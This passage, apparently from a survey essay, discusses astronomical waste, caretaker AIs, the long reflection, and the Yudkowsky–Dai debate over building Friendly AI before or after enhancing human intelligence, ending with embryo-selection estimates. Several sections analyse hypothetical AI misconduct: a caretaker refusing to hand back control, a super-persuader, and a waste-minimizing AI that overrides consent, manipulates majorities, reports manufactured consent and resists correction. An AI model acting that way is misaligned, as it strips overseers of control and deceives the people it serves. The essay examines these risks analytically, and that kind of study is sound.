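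LessWrong's *Nanny AI* reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who suggested that building a safe caretaker would require solving most or all of the problems of building a Friendly AI. Goertzel has a good answer to part of this, since a machine that doesn't radically rewrite itself doesn't need goals that stay stable through such rewriting. But one of his safeguards brings back another part of the problem, because avoiding everything that a majority would oppose with full knowledge requires predicting the informed wishes of billions of people, which is a smaller version of extrapolated volition. The caretaker would also have the goal of preventing technologies that threaten its ability to carry out its other goals, and if it misunderstood its instructions, it might treat the tools for repairing it as threats. Goertzel would also give it the goal of listening to people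 who think it has misread its goals, but he admits that it could misread that one too.

The handover is the hardest part to get right. A 1 percent chance that the caretaker never gives up control, and keeps humanity on Earth for good, would lose about as much as a delay of 10 million years. A fixed deadline reduces that danger, but the caretaker would then have to hand over in year 200 even if nobody had yet learned how to build a safe successor. The waste argument would clearly favor an extension, since another two centuries would lose so little, but the same reasoning would justify every later extension. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel's later paper, considers both a caretaker that only delays superintelligence and one that holds it back forever. On the total view, holding it back forever could itself be an existential catastrophe.

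Bostrom and colleagues describe a more limited protection that they call conditional stabilization. Some government or group could impose global surveillance or suppress a dangerous technology, but would do so only when needed to prevent a catastrophe. This lowers the risk of a permanent guardian, but it depends on somebody recognizing the danger in time.

### The long reflection and its critics

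With humanity safe, people could take as long as they needed to decide what to do with the rest of the universe. In *The precipice*, Toby Ord proposes that humanity first bring existential risk down and keep it low, then reflect, and only then commit to a course. MacAskill treats this long reflection as one possible form of viatopia, his term for a state from which society can steer itself towards a near-best future without knowing in advance what that future looks like. In a viatopia, existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and people make major decisions thoughtfully. Forethought published his essay on the idea in January 2026.

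Critics doubt that anyone could arrange this safely. Robin Hanson has objected that stopping everyone on Earth from making irreversible choices would take something like a world government, and that a government with that much power may be hard to remove. Goertzel concedes that his caretaker has a similar problem, since either the great powers would have to install it together or one party would have to impose it on everyone else.

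The deliberation could also go wrong without a tyrant. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that society might cling to the values of the early twenty-first century, or that its values might drift into something worthless. People could also become so afraid of moral error that they stifled the freedom that moral progress needs. Bostrom and colleagues raise the possibility of a "super-persuader", an AI able to talk almost anyone into almost anything. If such an AI were in use, even a unanimous vote after 10,000 years of debate would not show that people had good reasons for their choice. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that consent might count only when a person has a qualified AI adviser of their own.

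Here too, the remaining risk of catastrophe matters more than the resources wasted by waiting. If that risk were one in a million per year, 10,000 years of reflection would lose about 1 percent of the future in expectation, a thousand times as much as the delay itself. Reflecting for that long makes sense only if the period is extraordinarily safe or the later centuries still bring large improvements.

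Some of the criticism applies only to an extreme version in which everyone stops doing things and talks. People could carry on with ordinary life, and even settle the solar system, while leaving the fate of 20 billion galaxies undecided. They could also try out very different societies, which would probably teach them more about good lives than argument alone. They would need to prevent only a few kinds of action, including launching probes that claim distant galaxies and building institutions that nobody can reform. Enforcing even these limits would take considerable power, so Hanson's objection still applies, though to a lesser extent.

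The reflection might also fail to produce agreement, and people would then have to bargain. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) consider whether a minority that wants what is morally best could get most of it through trade. They discuss the danger that people could extract concessions by threatening to create things that others find terrible. Many people would consider a fair settlement a success, but a settlement that rewarded threats might be worse than no bargaining at all.

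### Claiming the galaxies before deciding

An AI might immediately send probes to distant galaxies, with instructions to hold the resources there until humanity decides how to use them. People could then take time to reflect and lose almost nothing, because the probes would already be on their way to galaxies that would otherwise move out of reach. The probes could still receive the decision, since a message travels at the speed of light and would catch up with any ship that was even slightly slower.

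But claiming the galaxies early saves few of them. By Ord's figures, a delay of 10,000 years loses about 0.0002 percent of the reachable galaxies. If claiming them early carried a 1 percent chance of dividing them in a way that permanently wasted half their value, the expected loss would be 0.5 percent, or 2,500 times as much.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the first wave of settlement could capture nearly all the resources humanity will ever have, because a star system may be easier to defend than to attack. If everyone could keep what they reached first, a few of the most aggressive people might own the universe. Dividing it equally among everyone alive at the time would give galaxies to people with no use for them, and some owners might use their share to do harm. Even putting a probe on every star and leaving the use of the resources open wouldn't be neutral, because some environmentalists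 might think the only good outcome is to leave most of the cosmos untouched.

The probes would also have to keep following orders for billions of years. Anyone who could build such probes could use them to make a bad decision permanent as easily as to wait for a good one.

Claiming resources early makes more sense in special circumstances. If aliens are close, claiming resources now instead of reflecting for 10,000 years first could save about 0.007 percent of them, which is still small. If the reflection would last 10 million years, claiming early would save around 0.2 percent even without competition. A stronger reason is the fear that a reckless group on Earth will take the galaxies first, but a caretaker could prevent that by stopping the launch, without committing anyone to anything.

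### How much is enough?

A modest AI might give everyone a long, healthy and free life and leave the stars alone. The common-sense utopia of a hundred billion people would fit around a few stars. Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster alone could support 10²³ biological humans, so this future would hold about a trillionth of the people it could. The total view counts the missing people as a loss, but someone who mainly wants humanity to be safe and happy might not.

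Whether the unused stars count as waste depends on how value grows with resources. On linear views, doubling the resources doubles the value that people can create. The total view is roughly linear at large scales. Other values are saturating, so a limited amount of resources satisfies them almost completely. For example, a person who wants to grow old among friends in a pleasant town would gain almost nothing from a second galaxy. Bostrom observes that waste is the dominant consideration in theories that add up value linearly, but matters much less where value saturates.

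A moral view that sets an upper limit on value doesn't necessarily saturate in practice. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, including everything far beyond human reach, then anything humanity does is a small addition to a very large total. Over so small a range, the view is close to linear, so every galaxy still matters.

The difference between the two kinds of value makes sharing easy. Bostrom and colleagues give a much smaller example. Paying everyone alive in 2018 $40,000 a year out of 5 percent of world output would require the economy to grow by a factor of 50 to 75, or about six doublings. Such a policy would be ruinous today but might be cheap after a successful AI transition. They call the general principle epsilon-magnanimity, after the mathematician's symbol for a very small amount. When resources are vast, the priority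 is to set aside at least some for values that take only a little to satisfy.

They illustrate this with a planner who cares mostly about consumers' wish for cheap meat and a little about animals. The planner permits factory farming in a poor society but ends it in a sufficiently rich one, where the cost of ending it is trivial and even slight concern for animals is enough. So whether the people in charge care about others at all matters much more than how strongly they care.

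Giving the entire Milky Way to those who want humanity to continue in a familiar form looks like a generous bargain for both sides. People with linear values would give up one galaxy in 20 billion, and they lose one every four months anyway as space expands.

Dividing the universe's resources doesn't settle every disagreement. Someone who thinks that settlement spreads suffering wants everyone to leave the galaxies empty, and receiving a small share of them wouldn't satisfy that wish. Two groups with linear values can divide the universe equally, but if each considers the other's use worthless, each will see half of it as wasted. The design expected to waste the least on one view may therefore be expected to waste a great deal on another. An AI that gave some room to several views would reduce the chance of losing nearly everything by anyone's standard.

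In 2014, Wei Dai proposed an unusual argument for sharing. Suppose a total utilitarian and an egoist don't yet know whether the universe can support a large amount of computation or a vastly larger one. Both would gain from a deal in which the egoist gets the utilitarian's money if the universe turns out to be small, and the utilitarian gets some of the egoist's if it turns out to be enormous, because extra influence is worth much more to the utilitarian in that case. Present cosmology suggests the smaller universe. A person drawn to both views might therefore act as if the deal had been made and give less weight to astronomical waste. The argument is ingenious, but nobody made the deal, and it isn't clear why the person's utilitarian side should give up influence because of it.

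In a later post, *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai suggested that the stakes might extend beyond our universe, for example if we live in a simulation and our choices affect the much larger world outside it. MacAskill and Moorhouse include simulations and infinite amounts of value among the questions that future people could get badly wrong. Nobody knows whether such ideas matter in practice, but a civilization with fixed goals couldn't respond if they did.

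### Is a universe run by an unaligned AI wasted?

In most calculations of this kind, a future controlled by a misaligned superintelligence has no value, and MacAskill counts such a takeover as an outcome of roughly zero value. That seems right for an AI that covers the galaxies with tiny smiling faces, one of Yudkowsky's examples of a badly chosen goal. It is less obvious for an AI that has experiences and relationships and builds its own civilization. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that some unaligned AIs might be worthwhile successors to humanity, and that people should try to find out which ones.

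How an AI should use the universe's resources depends partly on what makes a life good. If only pleasure matters, the value of the AI's civilization depends on whether it contains happy minds. It would also need real friendship and understanding if those matter too. Nobody can yet tell whether a given AI has any experiences, so even someone with a settled theory of value couldn't apply it with confidence.

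Assigning a small value to futures run by a misaligned AI only slightly weakens the case for safety. Suppose that a misaligned AI would achieve 10 percent of what an aligned one would. Raising the chance of alignment from 50 to 60 percent would then improve the expected future by about 16 percent instead of 20, which still far outweighs the loss from a 10,000-year delay under the astronomical waste argument. The case for safety would weaken more if people would also use the universe poorly. If a future under human control reached only a tenth of the best feasible value, and one run by an unaligned AI reached a twentieth, losing control would halve the future's value instead of destroying it.

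The value could also be negative. Bostrom and colleagues warn that it may become easy to create enormous numbers of digital minds, and that their suffering might go unnoticed, since a program may have no way to express it. An unaligned AI that used suffering minds as tools would produce a worse outcome than an empty universe. Designers who don't know which kind of successor they would get have little reason to count on a good one.

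### Why a waste-minimizing AI might overrule people

An AI designed to minimize waste might measure it in potential lives lost. Even on Bostrom's lowest estimate, a one-second delay loses over a thousand times as many potential lives as there are people alive today. If the AI gave each potential person the same weight as an existing one, it would judge stopping to ask permission to be worse than killing everyone who might refuse.

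Measuring the loss as a fraction makes speed seem less urgent, but it doesn't remove the conflict. An AI that cares only about avoiding that loss will sacrifice anything it gives no weight to, such as people's consent, for a gain of one part in a billion. The risk that people will choose not to use the resources gives it a much stronger motive than impatience does. If there is a 1 percent chance that they will eventually decide to leave the stars as a nature reserve, then letting them choose loses an expected 1 percent of everything, which to the AI is as bad as waiting 10 million years. The same calculation would lead it to resist correction. Yudkowsky notes that a machine that maximizes a fixed goal won't let anyone change that goal, because a version of itself with different aims would achieve less of it.

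The AI might not need force, because if it were persuasive enough, it could get people to agree to immediate settlement and then truthfully report that they had consented. If it were told to obey the majority, it could still change the majority's mind. Designers who want to limit waste therefore have to give the AI other goals too, including an unwillingness to steer the decision it is waiting for. Waiting would waste little by the designers' own standard, because people could take a thousand years to decide and lose only a millionth of the future.

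## What were the original arguments for each route?

Waiting does more harm before a superintelligence exists than afterwards, so anyone who wants to postpone launching one needs a good reason. Wei Dai's reason, in his 2011 post, was that people of present ability may be unable to build a Friendly AI at all. Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 for building Friendly AI without waiting for enhanced researchers, because he thought somebody else would probably build an unfriendly AI in the meantime.

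### The 747 and the bird

Yudkowsky (2008) assumed that some mind would eventually exceed the present upper limit on intelligence. People would have to survive their first encounter with such a mind unaided, but if they did, they could have smarter help with later problems. He asked whether that first mind could be an enhanced human. He wanted to settle whether this was possible before discussing whether it was desirable, so that nobody would become attached to an impossible option.

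He took the extreme case of a whole brain emulation that scientists gradually upgrade to superintelligence. A computer that simulates all the relevant biology needs far more computing power than the brain has. The most likely way to scan a brain in enough detail is molecular nanotechnology, which would probably also produce desktop computers more powerful than all human brains combined. Researchers would have had very detailed pictures of working neural circuits for some years before the first complete scan. To upgrade the scanned mind, they would also need to know how the brain's parts contribute to intelligence. By then they would already have more computing power, and probably better cognitive science, than they needed to build an AI.

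Yudkowsky compared building AI to building a 747 from scratch, and enhancing human intelligence to inflating a bird to the size of a 747. He argued that although the bird already flies, nobody could enlarge it that much without understanding flight, and someone who understood flight would find it easier to build the aeroplane first and then use it to upgrade the bird.

This is a good argument against expecting upgraded emulations before AI. It is weaker against embryo selection, which needs only a statistical link between DNA and intelligence, not a theory of how the brain works. Yudkowsky said his case was deliberately extreme, and he had a different answer to milder methods. He argued that caffeine may make some people a little smarter but won't make anyone substantially smarter than Einstein, so it might be better to find an extremely smart living person and give them the problem.

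That answer doesn't account for how many people would be needed. Dai wanted many more people at the level of John von Neumann, which he put at an IQ of 180 or above. If scores followed the normal curve that far out, about one person in 20 million would reach 180, or roughly 400 in a world of 8 billion, and most of them would be busy with something else. A talent search couldn't find thousands of such people, but a successful enhancement programme might produce them.

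### When is waiting fatal?

Yudkowsky also had practical doubts about enhancement. He feared that biology would be slow to work with and that regulators would refuse to approve experiments on humans. Even geniuses take years to learn their field. But he objected mainly to a plan that "fails catastrophically if human intelligence enhancement takes longer than building AI".

Suppose enhanced researchers would be ready in 40 years, and people who care about Friendly AI must decide whether to work on it in the meantime.

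- If a careless group would finish an AI in 20 years, staying out removes the only careful competitor, and the enhanced researchers come too late.
- If nobody could finish an AI in less than 100 years, the enhanced researchers will take over anyway, and the earlier work does no harm.
- If the careful group would finish in 30 years and get it wrong, while everyone else would need at least 50, staying out prevents a catastrophe.

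Yudkowsky thought that deliberately not working on Friendly AI could help only in a "relatively small region of possibility" and would otherwise be irrelevant or harmful.

His view of politics also favored building Friendly AI first. He argued that a single group can speed up a desirable technology, but slowing down a dangerous one requires a majority, and abandoning it altogether tends to require everyone. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, he wrote, but vastly easier than achieving a global political change. If the first machine to pass some threshold of intelligence determines what happens to everyone, one careful group could in principle save the world by building that machine. He therefore advised people who wanted enhancement first to work on speeding it up, and said it would be difficult to persuade him to slow down.

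Enhancement would have its own dangers. A change in neurotransmitter balance can be enough to trigger schizophrenia, and Yudkowsky expected the risk of insanity to grow as a brain moved further from its natural design. A malicious enhanced person might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI. He granted that a kind human starts out with all the moral complexity that an AI would lack. But engineers can design an AI from the beginning with the safety margins that evolution did not give the brain.

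Yudkowsky wrote that he did "not assign strong confidence" to the claim that Friendly AI is easier or safer than enhancing humans, though his later critics sometimes implied he was more certain. He added that he might switch jobs if someone found a method that was easier, safer and powerful enough to matter. He has since moved a long way toward favoring enhancement, but in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares still call it very uncertain whether a plan based on enhancement would work.

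### Is Friendly AI beyond present ability?

Dai agreed with Yudkowsky that humanity eventually needs a Friendly superintelligence, whether people build it from scratch or by improving human minds. He expected that without one, either an unfriendly superintelligence would appear or civilization would collapse. But he thought that people of present ability had a low chance of building a Friendly one, even with unlimited money.

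He reasoned that there must be a minimum level of intelligence below which the chance of building a Friendly AI is negligible. The minimum for an unfriendly AI is lower, since its builders have one fewer problem to solve. Humans seem "at best just barely smart enough" to build the unfriendly kind, and it would be surprising if the two minimums were the same. So the minimum for Friendly AI is probably above human intelligence.

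The conclusion follows only if humans are just barely smart enough to build an unfriendly AI. If we are well above that minimum, we might also be above the higher minimum for building a Friendly one. Dai offered this premise as an intuition, and one reader pointed out that humans look barely smart enough to do many things when those things are first becoming possible. The first powered flights covered a few hundred feet, but that was little evidence of how far people were above the minimum intelligence needed for aviation.

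Dai had a separate argument about timing. Friendly AI is at least as hard to build as unfriendly AI, so a careful team always starts at a disadvantage to a careless one. The difficulty of enhancing humans isn't tied to the difficulty of AI in this way. Enhancement could turn out to be quick even if AI is slow, so he thought it had a better chance than Friendly AI of arriving before unfriendly AI.

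Embryo selection takes decades even if AI takes ten years, and the enhanced researchers would then have to build a Friendly AI before anyone builds an unfriendly one. So Dai's comparison works only if people can delay AI that long, and his proposal included trying to delay "all significant AI efforts".

He also disputed Yudkowsky's claim that work on Friendly AI does no harm if AI turns out to be the harder problem. He argued that the work could draw money and talent away from enhancement, prompt others to compete, and leak useful ideas to them. The team might also build an unfriendly AI by accident, and the team would have trouble campaigning against AI while building one.

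These effects enlarge Yudkowsky's "small region". In the earlier example, suppose careless groups would need 50 years on their own, but only 35 with ideas leaked from the careful group. Then the careful group's work brings the first AI forward to five years before the enhanced researchers are ready, even if that group never launches an AI. One suggestion in the discussion was to study topics that wouldn't help build an unfriendly AI, such as the nature of ethics, and avoid those that would, such as how a machine should reason about uncertain logical claims.

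### How accident risk could rise with ability

Dai expected the risk of an accident to rise with the builders' intelligence and then fall, because very unintelligent builders can't produce a dangerous AI and highly intelligent ones can presumably make it Friendly. The risk is the chance that their machine works multiplied by the chance that a working machine is unfriendly.

| Builders' ability | Chance the machine works | Chance a working machine is Friendly | Chance of an accident | Chance of success |
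|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Middling | 80% | 10% | 72% | 8% |
| Very high | 95% | 90% | 9.5% | 85.5% |

Small improvements in ability are dangerous when builders are on the rising side of the curve. Going from low to middling ability raises the chance of success by 8 percentage points and the chance of an accident by 71. Dai's claim that humans are just barely smart enough to build an unfriendly AI would place us on that side, or close to the peak. His two intuitions together therefore support a large increase in ability, or a halt until people achieve one, much more strongly than they support enhancement in general.

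The curve describes builders who go ahead with the project. Dai also expected smarter people to see the danger more clearly and, because the extra safety work would seem smaller to them, to be less tempted to skimp on it. A reader asked for evidence that researchers of von Neumann's ability would have even twice the chance of success. Dai answered that if such researchers couldn't attempt the project without unacceptable risk, they would realize this and look for a less direct approach. This answer depends on their judgement rather than their technical skill, and the two may not improve at the same rate.

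### Would a failed enhancement leave more of the future to humans?

Dai thought that a disastrous enhancement effort would be more likely than a disastrous AI project to leave a future at least partly influenced by human values. A person who had become much more intelligent and somewhat ruthless might still care about friendship or beauty, whereas an AI with a badly chosen goal might pursue nothing that people would recognize as valuable.

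This seems right for biological enhancement, where the changes are limited and many different people receive them. It is less reliable for a heavily edited emulation, which could lose its human concerns along the way. The malicious genius Yudkowsky described could also still destroy everything by building an AI. Muehlhauser noted another danger in 2013, which is that emulation research might first teach people how to build "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any particular person.

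Emulation could also leave humanity with two dangerous transitions. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to part of Bostrom's 2014 book, explains that AI might still follow after emulations arrive. This second transition should be less explosive, since the emulations would already be numerous and fast, and minds closer to the AI's own level should find it easier to control. But people would first have to get through the arrival of the emulations. The guide says that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on the combined risk of both is unclear. *TheCentralArgument Map*, a diagram of the reasoning in Bostrom's book, lists cognitive enhancement both as a way to prepare for superintelligence and as a danger, because it is itself one path to superintelligence. The diagram also includes a reason to start AI research early, which is that society may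 not prepare seriously until the work is under way.

Justin Shovelain also leaned towards enhancement and had independently circulated a draft along much the same lines as Dai's argument. Dai reported that most of the two dozen people who saw the draft agreed or nearly agreed with it. This is a useful record of opinion in a small community, but it is weak evidence about who was right, because Shovelain had chosen the readers.

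Roko, a LessWrong user, had earlier suggested raising intelligence across the population to reduce existential risk. Critics objected that smarter people would also be better at dangerous research. One reader replied that if more intelligence is bad, less should be good, and that it would be an amazing coincidence if the present level were ideal. This is a version of the reversal test, which Bostrom and Toby Ord devised to expose status quo bias.

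The test shifts the burden of proof but doesn't settle this case. The critics worried about the order in which discoveries arrive, and a general increase in intelligence could speed up dangerous technology more than the defences against it. Someone who fears this could consistently say that a slightly less intelligent world would be safer, because it would approach the same dangers more slowly.

### Replies from the race and from accumulated knowledge

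The most serious reply to Dai was that he had left out competition. One reader argued that if people are smart enough to build an unfriendly AI, economic, political and psychological pressures will lead them to build it within a few decades, and smarter children will probably arrive too late. Dai answered that a Friendly AI built without enhancing human intelligence first would probably arrive too late as well, because an unfriendly AI is easier to build.

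Each side was right about the weakness of the other's plan. In a fast race to build AI, present researchers are unlikely to finish a Friendly AI first, and enhanced researchers are unlikely even to have started. The main advantage of building Friendly AI directly in that case is that work can begin without a two-decade wait, which matters only if the chance of success is more than negligible.

Other readers disputed the idea of a fixed minimum of ability. They argued that people build things with knowledge as well as intelligence, and that knowledge accumulates. Humans went from building windmills to building space shuttles although their brains hardly changed. Dai replied that people can invent a windmill with physical intuition and trial and error, but a space shuttle needs higher mathematics, which some people can never understand. His critic thought that a species only just able to invent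 windmills would eventually build space shuttles if it had institutions for doing science and its civilization didn't collapse first.

One reader expected humans to build some kind of AI within 500 years, citing theories discovered in the last 500, such as probability and formal accounts of causation. Dai thought 100 years was the longest period worth considering, because somebody would probably develop enhancement or emulation by then even without a special effort. With that limit, his minimum level of ability becomes largely a claim about speed. People today may be able to work out Friendly AI eventually, but the practical question is whether they can do so before an unfriendly AI arrives.

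Another suggestion was that if improving people were easier than improving machines, enhanced people might stay ahead of AI for good and see little reason to build one to replace themselves. Another reader answered that an AI needs only a certain absolute level of skill to start improving itself, and that making people smarter doesn't raise that level but could help them get an AI to it sooner. The same reader thought AI was about a decade away if properly funded, since it was mainly a software problem, while enhancement on that scale would have to replace or escape the brain's biology.

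### Muehlhauser's five considerations

In 2013, Muehlhauser listed five considerations about enhancing human intelligence before building Friendly AI. He said he had sketched his thoughts quickly and that colleagues at MIRI, including Yudkowsky, disagreed with some of them.

| Consideration | Muehlhauser's view |
|---|---|
| Friendly AI may need a large team with IQs above 200, while people at 130 to 170 could build an unfriendly AI by trial and error | Probably false |
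| Researchers might keep the enhancement for Friendly AI work alone | Very hard to arrange |
| Widespread enhancement would speed up economic growth and science | The most important point, and probably bad for safety |
| Enhanced people might be more rational and better at philosophy | Not clearly a large benefit |
| Designers' understanding might matter more, compared with hardware and accumulated knowledge | Probably true, but too small to decide the outcome |

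An IQ of 200 is an odd requirement, because on the normal curve it would occur about once in 75 billion people, so probably nobody alive has it and no test could measure it. Muehlhauser thought people with IQs of 130 to 170 could work out Friendly AI in 50 to 150 years if they studied the right problems and weren't racing against people trying to build an unfriendly AI. If they failed, he would blame a lack of rationality or philosophical skill, and he wasn't confident that either improves with IQ above about 140.

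His estimate does limited damage to the case for enhancement first, because enhancement could be the quicker way to a Friendly AI even if it is not strictly necessary. Suppose the problem would take present researchers 100 years, and enhanced researchers arrive after 30 years and work three times as fast. They would finish the remaining 70 years of work in a little over 23, so the whole project would take about 53 years. Both timetables require a long period without a race, and both fail if somebody launches an unfriendly AI in year 20.

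The estimate also leaves out the risk of error. A reader proposed asking how often a team with IQs of 150 would correctly believe it had built a Friendly AI, how often it would believe so wrongly, and whether a team with IQs of 200 would do better. This is a better question than whether the team could ever succeed, because people may get only one attempt, and a team that would find the right design after 100 years still fails if it launches a wrong one after 60.

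Muehlhauser's grim idea was that a health risk might limit who used enhancement. A powerful technique with, say, a 10 percent chance of causing cancer might appeal to a few people devoted to Friendly AI but not to AI researchers in general. Without such a deterrent, he expected everyone to adopt any technique that worked, and the resulting faster economic growth would bring unfriendly AI closer. He leaned towards thinking that slower growth gave humanity a better chance. He may have overestimated this problem for embryo selection, since a few thousand enhanced children wouldn't affect the world economy for decades. Another reader had once based a vote on similar worries about growth, but a year later had no idea whether growth was good or bad for the far future.

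### Would a "Friendly" AI built directly fail?

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he wouldn't recommend donations to the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). He imagined that the institute had built a superintelligence, had a formal argument that the AI's goals were Friendly, and had asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people to check it. Even then, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 percent.

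He admitted that he had no tight argument for that figure. Part of his reasoning came from a comment by Dai, which *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* reproduces. Dai wrote that cryptographers often prove a scheme secure and later find that the proof is wrong, or that their formal definition of security missed something. This still happens after decades of practice, and proving an AI Friendly looks harder. Karnofsky added that the machine might have good goals but a false picture of the world, and that nobody might notice until the machine had already made large changes. More generally, he thought complex plans usually fail when people can't test and correct them along the way.

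If the direct route has at most a 10 percent chance of success, even modest help from enhancement is valuable. At a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, doubling that chance would again justify a wait of almost 700 years, if nobody launched another AI in the meantime. But not all of Karnofsky's reasons favour enhancement. More capable people would find more of the errors in a proof, but they would still be relying entirely on a theory they couldn't test. If the lack of testing is the main problem, a different way of building AI would help more than more capable people would.

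That was Karnofsky's proposal. He distinguished agents, which work out the best action and carry it out, from tools, which show it to a person instead. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. He argued that a highly intelligent tool would be safer than an agent and could help people solve the problem of Friendly AI, perhaps making all the earlier theory obsolete. He was also more than 90 percent confident that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would end up seeming meaningless or unimportant. He pointed out that calling ordinary software "intelligent" often just means that it does what the programmer considers good.

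In the thread on Karnofsky's objection, a defender of the institute replied that not trying to build a Friendly AI is even worse, because an unfriendly one is then almost certain. This is a reason to avoid complacency, but not a reason to reject tools, enhancement or delay. Others in the thread worried that a failed attempt at Friendly AI might be worse than an AI indifferent to people. An AI that cares about humans but has one crucial sign reversed in its goals could keep them alive and make them suffer. If such near misses are likely, a careful team that narrowly fails may cause something worse than extinction, which strengthens the case for waiting until builders are very reliable.

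### Which premises has the later course of AI tested?

AI has proved easier than upgrading a scanned human brain, as Yudkowsky expected. AI systems now converse, write software and do advanced mathematics, while nobody has run a human mind as a program. Enhancement has not yet produced a researcher better than the best unenhanced people, so his worry about timing has also proved correct so far.

But his analogy now looks weaker on the question of understanding. He believed that nobody could build a 747 without understanding flight. Developers built today's AI largely by training very large networks on very large amounts of data, and they understand little of what goes on inside those networks. This is a problem for the direct route as he conceived it, because a team that must understand its machine to make it Friendly has to compete with teams that can build theirs without understanding them.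 It also fits the possibility, on Muehlhauser's list, that computing power and trial and error would be enough to build an unfriendly AI but not a Friendly one.

The prediction that competition would drive AI forward within decades also looks right, although no one has yet built the unfriendly superintelligence it described. The race has become far too expensive for the small, careful group Yudkowsky had in mind. Dai's warning that safety-minded projects could add to the competition was shrewd. People who gave safety as a reason founded both OpenAI and Anthropic, which are now among the leaders. Other companies would probably have raced without them, so it is hard to tell how much difference they made.

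Karnofsky's record is mixed. Early chatbots were close to the tools he described, since they gave answers and left people to act on them. Developers also improve their systems through repeated testing, and AI has advanced through many generations without the single sudden jump he doubted. But companies later built agents, because customers will pay for a machine that does the work itself. Whether an AI's goals are good is also still a meaningful question, and a whole field of research is now devoted to it.

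Nobody has tested Dai's central claim. The speed of progress suggests that humans are more than barely smart enough to build powerful AI, which removes one support for his argument that we fall below the minimum for Friendly AI but doesn't show that we are above it. If trial and error has made powerful AI easier without doing the same for Friendly AI, the gap between the two may be wider than he thought. The falling side of his inverted U is also untested, because there are no greatly enhanced researchers to compare with present ones. In 2025, tsvibt reported that several people had asked whether such researchers would simply build dangerous AI sooner, and collected the reasons for this worry in a companion piece, *HIA and X-risk part 2*.

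## How much can human intelligence be raised, and how soon?

No method available today can produce researchers much more intelligent than the best people alive. Parents can already choose among embryos, which might add three to seven IQ points to a child on average. Methods that might add fifty points or more depend on biology or engineering that nobody has made work in humans. Even an embryo enhanced this year would not become a researcher until the late 2040s.

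*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt), lists the possibilities. He calls the figures in its summary table "made-up numbers", so the overview is more useful for surveying the options than for forecasting. In *SFF's HSEE grant round*, a later list of projects that donors could fund, he favours methods that act on eggs, sperm and embryos. He thinks they are quite likely to work, and they could also reduce the risk of disease, which gives people a reason to develop them whatever they think about AI. But they help only future children, and researchers can't improve them as quickly as they could improve a machine.

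### Choosing among embryos

Thousands of DNA variants affect IQ, and nearly all of them have tiny effects. Researchers find them by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. They can then calculate a person's polygenic score by adding up the relevant variants, giving more weight to those more strongly linked to the trait. In embryo selection, a clinic fertilizes several eggs, takes a few cells from each embryo and has a laboratory calculate the scores. The parents then have the embryo with the highest score implanted.

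If there are *n* embryos, and *r* is the correlation between the score and IQ, the average gain over picking an embryo at random is

Gain = 15 × *r* × 0.71 × *E*(*n*)

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and the 0.71 adjusts for siblings differing less from one another than strangers do. *E*(*n*) is the average number of standard deviations by which the highest of *n* random draws from a normal curve exceeds the mean. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

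These values rise slowly because each extra embryo helps only if it beats all the others. The eleventh has a one-in-eleven chance of doing so and the thousandth a one-in-a-thousand chance, and the margin is usually small, so going from ten embryos to a thousand only about doubles the gain. A better score helps more, because one that accounts for four times as much of the variation in IQ doubles *r* and therefore the gain.

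Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, checked this reasoning with simulated embryos. They randomly paired the genomes of 919 young Greek men who had taken cognitive tests and simulated the children each pair might have. Their polygenic score accounted for 4.3 percent of the variation in IQ. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gained about 3 IQ points on average, and choosing the highest-scoring of five, a typical number for one round of IVF, gained about 2.5.

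Five years earlier, *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) had projected a much larger gain. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, reports that they simulated ten million couples and found an average gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten embryos. Both results use the same arithmetic but assume different tests. Shulman and Bostrom assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points among siblings, which corresponds to a score that captures half of all the variation in IQ, more than any existing score captures. Even with this generous assumption, they expected embryo selection alone to have a significant but probably not drastic effect on society over fifty years.

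### What the newest scores can do

A score that predicts a trait well among unrelated people may predict it less well among sibling embryos. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, by the group behind the 2019 study, explains that a score can predict a trait partly by picking up a person's ancestry or the home environment that the parents' genes helped to create. Siblings share both, so neither helps parents choose between embryos. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a survey of the companies that sell these tests, makes the same point and treats comparisons between siblings as the essential check.

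The embryo-testing company Herasight has now published such a comparison. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) tests its new score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health database, and 736 pairs of American children. In the British sample, the score's correlation with a reasoning test was 0.41 among people in general and 0.36 between siblings, so it kept most of its predictive power within families. The test is a noisy measure of intelligence because it has only 13 questions and takes a few minutes. After correcting for this noise and combining the two samples, the company's researchers estimated the correlation between siblings at about 0.45.

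In the formula above, 0.45 gives a gain of about 7 points from ten embryos and 5.5 from five. Without the correction, the gains are about 6 and 4.5. The correction is reasonable in principle, since parents care about a child's ability, not a score on a short quiz, but the result depends on an estimate of how noisy the quiz is.

The company withheld the exact method for calculating its score because it sells the test. One of the journal's three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the paper for that reason. The editor accepted it but acknowledged that nobody could independently verify how much variation the score predicts. The researchers repeated their checks with a score built from public data and found the same general pattern, so the secrecy mainly leaves the size of the claimed improvement in doubt.

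| Source | Average gain | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | 11.5 points from ten embryos | None possible, since the test they assume doesn't exist |
| Karavani and colleagues | About 3 points from ten | Academic study that used published genetic data |
| *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* | About 7 points from ten, by the formula above | Partial, because the recipe is secret |
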